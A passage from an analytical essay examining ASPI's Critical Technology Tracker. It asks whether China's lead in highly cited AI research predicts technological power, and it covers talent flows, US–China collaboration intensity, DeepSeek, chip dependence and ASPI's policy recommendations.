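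Johnston and Zegart (2026), in *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, traced individuals in this way, but only researchers who had contributed to the work of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Of the contributors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. Eighty had been affiliated with an American institution at some point. They were the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations each, and most are now in China. Thirteen had spent five years or more in the United States, and most of those also returned to China. How long they had spent in the United States did not predict whether they would stay.

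This is better evidence of researchers returning to China than ASPI's charts, because it follows the same people throughout. But it starts with people who worked on a Chinese company's research, so it will find many who live in China. A Chinese student who moved to California and joined Google would not be in the group, so the 70.3% can't be applied to Chinese AI researchers in general. The data do show that at least one leading Chinese company has drawn on people with experience in American research.

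### Collaboration between the two countries

Researchers also carry knowledge between countries by writing papers together. Joint work between American and Chinese researchers across the 74 technologies grew for decades and peaked in 2019, according to The Strategist's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*. In 2016, nearly half of China's international collaborations involved American scientists. That share has since fallen to just over a quarter, though the United States is still China's largest partner.

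A simple count of joint papers would understate the decline, because the number of papers in the dataset grew fivefold between 2005 and 2024. ASPI therefore calculates what it calls collaboration intensity:

I(A,B) = C(A,B) / √(R<sub>A</sub> × R<sub>B</sub>)

C(A,B) is the weighted amount of joint work between countries A and B in a year. A paper by one American and one Australian adds more to the American–Australian total than one that also has three German authors. R<sub>A</sub> and R<sub>B</sub> are the two countries' total research outputs, which ASPI calculates as it does for the main rankings. If joint work doubles while both countries' outputs quadruple, the intensity halves.

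ASPI divides by the geometric average, the square root of the product of the two countries' outputs, so that the larger country does not dominate the result. For outputs of 100 and 900, the geometric average is 300, compared with an ordinary average of 500.

By this measure, collaboration between the United States and China is gradually returning to its 2005 level. Meanwhile, China has collaborated more closely with other countries. Saudi Arabia rose from 46th to eighth among China's most intensive collaborators between 2005 and 2024, and Pakistan had reached seventh by 2019.

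ASPI links the American decline to security policies, above all the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage that mainly prosecuted academics for failing to disclose ties to Chinese institutions. The timing fits, and such prosecutions would understandably put researchers off. But the Covid-19 pandemic began just after the peak and cut off most travel between the countries, so timing alone can't separate the two causes.

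The British figures also suggest that policy alone does not drive collaboration. UK Research and Innovation, the national funding agency, cut its support for joint projects with China from £112 million in 2016 to £400,000 in 2022, but the intensity of collaboration merely levelled off from 2021. Researchers evidently found other ways to keep working together.

ASPI did not publish separate collaboration figures for AI. Times Higher Education reported that Digital Science found China was still the leading partner in AI research for the United States, Britain and the European Union in 2024. Overall research collaboration between the United States and China had peaked five years earlier.

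## Whether a research lead forecasts AI power, and how policy has used the claim

China publishes more of the most cited AI research than the United States does, and the gap has widened. ASPI builds a forecast and a set of policies on findings like this one. Its argument has four steps:

1. Highly cited papers lead to patented inventions.
2. A country that produces a large share of such papers will therefore probably become strong in the technology itself.
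3. If one country does most of the research, others may come to depend on it for the technology.
4. Democracies should therefore spend more on research and pool their efforts.

The evidence is good for the link between papers and patents, but gets thinner from there.

### From papers to patents

Poege, Harhoff and colleagues (2019) produced the patent figures that Gaida and colleagues rely on. For *Science quality and the value of inventions*, they matched 43 million Web of Science papers with 4.8 million inventions patented in Europe or the United States. They ranked papers by the citations each received from other papers in its first three years, so that a later successful patent could not inflate a paper's rank. Patents cited 40% of the papers in the top 1%, and larger shares of the papers in even narrower top groups.

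The tracker counts the most-cited 10% of papers, which includes many with fewer citations than the top 1%. Patents cite such papers less often, so across science as a whole they must cite less than 40% of the top 10%. The share may be higher in the technologies ASPI tracks, which are more applied than most science.

Poege and colleagues also found that better science is associated with more valuable inventions. The tenth of patents that drew on the most highly cited papers received about ten citations each from later American patents, compared with about five for patents that drew on the least cited papers or on none. AI is not where this evidence is strongest, because the relationship was weaker for computer science papers than for chemistry or physics papers, and the patents dated from 1985 to 2012, before most of the current AI boom.

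These results concern inventions rather than countries. Poege and colleagues still found the link between good science and valuable patents when they left out patents whose inventors or organisations had also written the papers. This complicates a national forecast, because organisations profit from research done elsewhere. An American company, for example, can build on a paper from Tsinghua University.

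### From papers to products

Electric batteries are ASPI's best example of a research lead that turned into an industrial one. According to Wong Leung and colleagues, China's share of high-impact battery research rose from 10% in 2003 to 75% in 2023, while the American share fell from 30% to 5%. China passed the United States in yearly output in 2013, and by 2022 it made 77% of the world's electric batteries. But China also reportedly spent $29 billion on subsidies and tax breaks for electric vehicle makers between 2009 and 2022. Research probably helped, but it's unclear from this case how much.

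Jet engines are a counterexample to the claim that a research lead forecasts technological power. China produced 63.1% of the high-impact research on them for 2019–2023 and had all of the top ten institutions. Yet David Lin of the Special Competitive Studies Project, one of the tracker's original funders, said that Chinese engines still fall short of the leading American and European models in performance, reliability and durability. You (2025) quoted him in *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies*, a news story for *Nature*.

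Wong Leung and colleagues explain cases like this by arguing that China sometimes leads in research because it is behind in the technology and trying to catch up. This is plausible, but it makes the rankings harder to use, because a large lead in papers can accompany a strong industry, as in batteries, or a weak one, as in engines. Readers have to look outside the tracker to find out which.

The delay between leading in papers and leading in patents also varies by field. In jet engines, China passed the United States in yearly high-impact papers in 2011, but the United States still filed more patents each year until 2019. In chip design, China took the lead in papers around 2020 and was also ahead in patent activity by 2023. A delay of eight years in one field and at most about three in the other gives little basis for predicting the timing in AI.

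Zhang called it "equivocation" to treat China's research output as evidence of technological dominance. According to Zhang, industry uses less than 4% of the research from Chinese universities, a much lower rate than in most industrial countries. Zhang blames a funding system based on rankings, which rewards quick results and imitating existing work. In older industries such as chips and pharmaceuticals, Western companies also hold dense collections of patents that make it hard for newcomers to catch up.

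The 4% figure covers university research in general, whereas the tracker counts only the most cited tenth of papers, which companies are presumably more likely to use. A larger volume of research can also make up for a low rate. In machine learning, China's share of these papers was 2.4 times the American share for 2019–2023, so the United States would get more products from its research only if its papers led to products more than 2.4 times as often as Chinese ones. Zhang gives no separate rate for AI, so the general figure isn't enough to settle the matter.

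Steven Hai, a political economist at Xi'an Jiaotong–Liverpool University in Suzhou, said the tracker is a good measure of academic momentum but cannot capture a country's overall ability to innovate. ASPI agrees, with Cohen and colleagues writing that the tracker measures research performance, not overall strength. However, they also called it a lead indicator of a country's future capability, a claim that needs evidence.

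ASPI already has much of the data needed to properly test whether a research lead forecasts an industrial one. It could compare the 2003–2007 research rankings in all 64 technologies with market share or product quality ten or fifteen years later. Its reports discuss the technologies one at a time, and batteries and solar panels are striking examples. A full count would show how many research leaders never became industrial leaders.

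The rankings also miss unpublished work. Wong Leung and colleagues point out that American research peaked earlier than Chinese research in some sensitive fields, possibly because Americans moved their work into classified or company laboratories sooner. Part of the American decline in the rankings could therefore be a decline in publishing. This matters a great deal in AI, where companies have reason to keep better training methods secret.

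### What the data had predicted before DeepSeek

In January 2025, shares in the American chipmaker Nvidia plunged after DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, announced a powerful and reportedly inexpensive AI model. The Strategist responded that this advance in China's AI industry was "in fact foreseeable" from the tracker. It cited China's large lead in machine learning papers and the high rank of Tsinghua University, where several of DeepSeek's key researchers had studied.

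ASPI wrote this after the event. Five months earlier, Wong Leung and colleagues had published projections of paper counts, such as when China would pass the United States in yearly output on natural language processing. The projections did not cover the quality or cost of AI models, and low cost was a large part of what surprised investors. The same report had found that Chinese companies ranked surprisingly low in research, so anyone using it to guess where a breakthrough would come from would have looked to the Chinese Academy of Sciences or Tsinghua before a small company whose founder came from a hedge fund.

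Gaida and colleagues came closer to a forecast in 2023, when they asked whether the United States could overturn "China's potential future leadership in AI". But they gave no date, so their question was equally compatible with DeepSeek succeeding in 2025, in 2035 or not at all.

A forecast also depends on which ranking is used. DeepSeek's model works with language, and the United States still narrowly led in natural language processing at the time. ASPI stressed machine learning after a Chinese success, but it could have pointed to natural language processing if the success had been American.

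The Strategist also quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that the core research team was "all local" and included nobody who had trained or worked extensively abroad. Johnston and Zegart later found that 80 contributors to DeepSeek's research had once held American affiliations. Both can be true, since a core team is smaller than a list of contributors, but DeepSeek's success did not come purely from Chinese institutions.

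A weaker version of ASPI's claim is correct. Before 2025, the tracker could have corrected the belief that China lacked the researchers to build a strong AI model. That is useful, but it is much less than predicting DeepSeek. The Strategist then warned of similar Chinese advances in other technologies, but China leads in 57 of 64 technologies, so almost any Chinese success would fit that warning. To test its foresight, ASPI would have to name particular advances and dates beforehand, then count its misses as well as its successes.

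### American models and Chinese papers in 2026

In late 2026, the strongest public AI models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and trail the American models by some months. Yet in its March 2026 update, ASPI rated machine learning and generative AI as being at high risk of a Chinese monopoly.

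Whether this counts against the forecast depends on when Gaida's "five or ten years" began. If they began in 2023, when Gaida gave that estimate, it is too early to judge. Counting from 2017, when China took the lead in yearly machine learning papers, seems fairer because the claim is about what follows a research lead. The ten years would then end in 2027, which leaves little time for the forecast to come true.

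ASPI could reply that research is only one of the things a country needs. Wong Leung and colleagues wrote in 2024 that American restrictions on chip sales were hindering China's progress in several AI technologies. If Chinese companies are behind because they are short of chips, China's research may be as good as the rankings suggest and still not produce the best models. This is a reasonable defence of the rankings, but it weakens them as a forecast, because predicting which country will have the best model would then require knowing at least as much about chips as about papers.

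Unpublished company research could also explain the mismatch. Wong Leung and colleagues judged American strength in language processing partly by a product, citing OpenAI's GPT-4 as evidence.

The tracker still has some value despite the mismatch, because a gap of some months is small and a country with little AI research would be unlikely to get so close. Having the best model is also only one part of AI power. Lin told You that China's research on cloud computing and edge computing, which processes data close to where people use it, "probably reflects the urgency" of moving AI from the laboratory into deployment. China could have slightly weaker models and still use AI more widely in its factories or armed forces.

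The tracker is reasonable evidence that China will be among the leaders in AI, but poor evidence about who will be first. If China keeps a threefold research lead until 2033 and American companies still have the best models then, even a loose version of the forecast will be hard to defend.

### Dependence without a research lead

In its March 2026 update, ASPI argues that in technologies with a high monopoly risk, the main problem for other countries is now avoiding dependence on China rather than catching up with it.

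Advanced chips are a good test because the world already depends on a few suppliers. Taiwan makes most of these chips, and ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to produce the most advanced ones. But in 2019–2023 the Netherlands ranked only 20th in research on chip design and fabrication. Under ASPI's rule, the field had a low monopoly risk because no country dominated the research, so the rule missed one of the world's most important concentrations of supply.

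ASPI's partial answer is that the Netherlands ranked second in 2003–2007, so its present position may rest on older research, as Taiwan's may. However, the Dutch electronics company Philips, which ranked third among institutions in those years, had been an early investor in both ASML and TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker. The industry may therefore have funded good research as well as grown out of it.

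The restrictions in the chip dispute also concern goods rather than papers, and neither the United States nor China needed a lead in published research to impose them. The United States limited exports of chips and the tools for making them, and China responded with limits on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking.

### What ASPI wants governments to do

Gaida and colleagues made 23 recommendations in 2023, addressed mostly to the United States and its partners. The main ones were:

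- **Investment funds.** Governments should set up sovereign wealth funds for critical technologies and add 0.5–0.7% of gross national income to them each year. A country with an income of $1 trillion would pay in $5–7 billion a year. Part of the money would go to risky projects with large potential benefits.
- **Technology visas.** Members of groups such as AUKUS and the Quad (the United States, India, Japan and Australia) should let each other's researchers move and work freely, with an easier path to permanent residency.
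- **Shared intelligence analysis.** The Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and Japan should build a joint centre to study Chinese technology, starting with public sources.

Several of the other proposals, such as paying doctoral students at least the minimum wage, would make sense whatever China did. Others have obvious drawbacks. Gaida and colleagues wanted governments to consider narrow export controls on people, which would stop some experts from working on sensitive technologies in rival countries. They acknowledged that this was controversial and that governments would have to balance it against freedom of movement. They also recommended more funding for technology policy think tanks, a group that includes ASPI.

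Part of the case for acting together rests on adding up countries' research shares. Wong Leung and colleagues found that the three AUKUS countries combined were on a par with China in adversarial AI but trailed it in advanced robotics and autonomous systems. In machine learning, the four countries ranked behind China together produced 27.6% of the high-impact research in 2019–2023, against China's 36.5%. But combined shares measure only what the countries produce separately, so they don't show that the countries would produce more by working together, or that a joint programme would be better than several competing ones.

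Zhang worried that the recommendations could set back science as a whole by splitting the international research community and making it harder to work on shared problems such as climate change and public health. That would be a serious loss in AI, where American and Chinese researchers have learned a great deal from each other. ASPI would presumably answer that it wants to limit some of this learning. In that case, the disagreement is about security, and better citation data would not resolve it.

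### Being cited and changing a decision

ASPI has also tailored the data to particular policies. Its *AUKUS relevant technologies top 10 country snapshot* (June 2023) ranked countries in technologies that matter to the defence pact. It warned that turning research into major technological gains also takes investment, effective manufacturing and suitable regulation.

The tracker has readers beyond defence ministries. The University of Utah's research office, for example, published a summary of the December 2025 update on its website, titled *Global Tech Landscape Shifts in ASPI’s 2025 Critical Technology Tracker*. This shows that people find the rankings worth passing on. To show that the tracker changed a policy, someone would need to find a government that changed its plans after seeing the rankings.

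The tracker launched in March 2023, so it could not have prompted the CHIPS and Science Act, the large US subsidy programme for chipmaking passed in August 2022, or the US restrictions on chip exports to China that followed in October. The act instead influenced the report, in which Gaida and colleagues cited it as a model for other countries.

Australia's National AI Plan came out on 2 December 2025, one day after that year's tracker update, as Asia Times noted. The plan would have been drafted before the update appeared, so the timing is not evidence of influence. Likewise, Australia was already negotiating to join Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, when ASPI argued in March 2026 that its new results made joining more important.

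Wong Leung and colleagues wrote in August 2024 that all 23 recommendations remained relevant, which suggests that governments had not done most of what ASPI wanted in the first year and a half. But influence can be slower and less direct. A minister who keeps hearing that China leads in 57 of 64 technologies may become more willing to fund research without ever mentioning the tracker.

### The charge that ASPI promotes a China threat

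Chinese commentators have accused ASPI of using the tracker to make China look dangerous. Zhang Jingjuan, a columnist for the Chinese news site Guancha quoted by Asia Times, called ASPI "a notorious anti-China think tank" and said it exaggerates China's lead to push the AUKUS countries into closer security cooperation with Japan and South Korea. Wong Leung and colleagues did suggest that combining AUKUS research with that of Japan and South Korea would help close the gap with China.

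Another commentator, writing as "Copper Pea", claims that about 57% of ASPI's funding comes from arms companies such as Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and BAE Systems. The commentator cites "public information", but Asia Times gives no document or year for the figure, so it is a poor basis for any conclusion. ASPI's annual reports list its funding sources and are the right place to check it. None of the funders ASPI has named for the tracker itself is an arms company. ASPI's standing answer to questions about its funders is that it remains independent in its research and "in all editorial judgements".

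The quoted commentators attack ASPI's motives more than its counts. Questioning its motives is a weak objection to the counts, since Digital Science used a different database and also found China ahead in the volume of AI research. Zhang's criticism is hard to combine with theirs, because Zhang thinks ASPI makes China look stronger than it is.

The charge is stronger when applied to how ASPI interprets its results. The monopoly rule treats all countries alike, and in 2023 it gave the United States a medium rating in quantum computing, where eight of the top ten institutions were American. Gaida and colleagues described this lead as a "mitigating factor" that offset China's strength in secure communications, rather than as a dependence that other countries should reduce. That is a political judgement that does not follow from the data, though it is a natural one for an Australian think tank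 to make about an ally.
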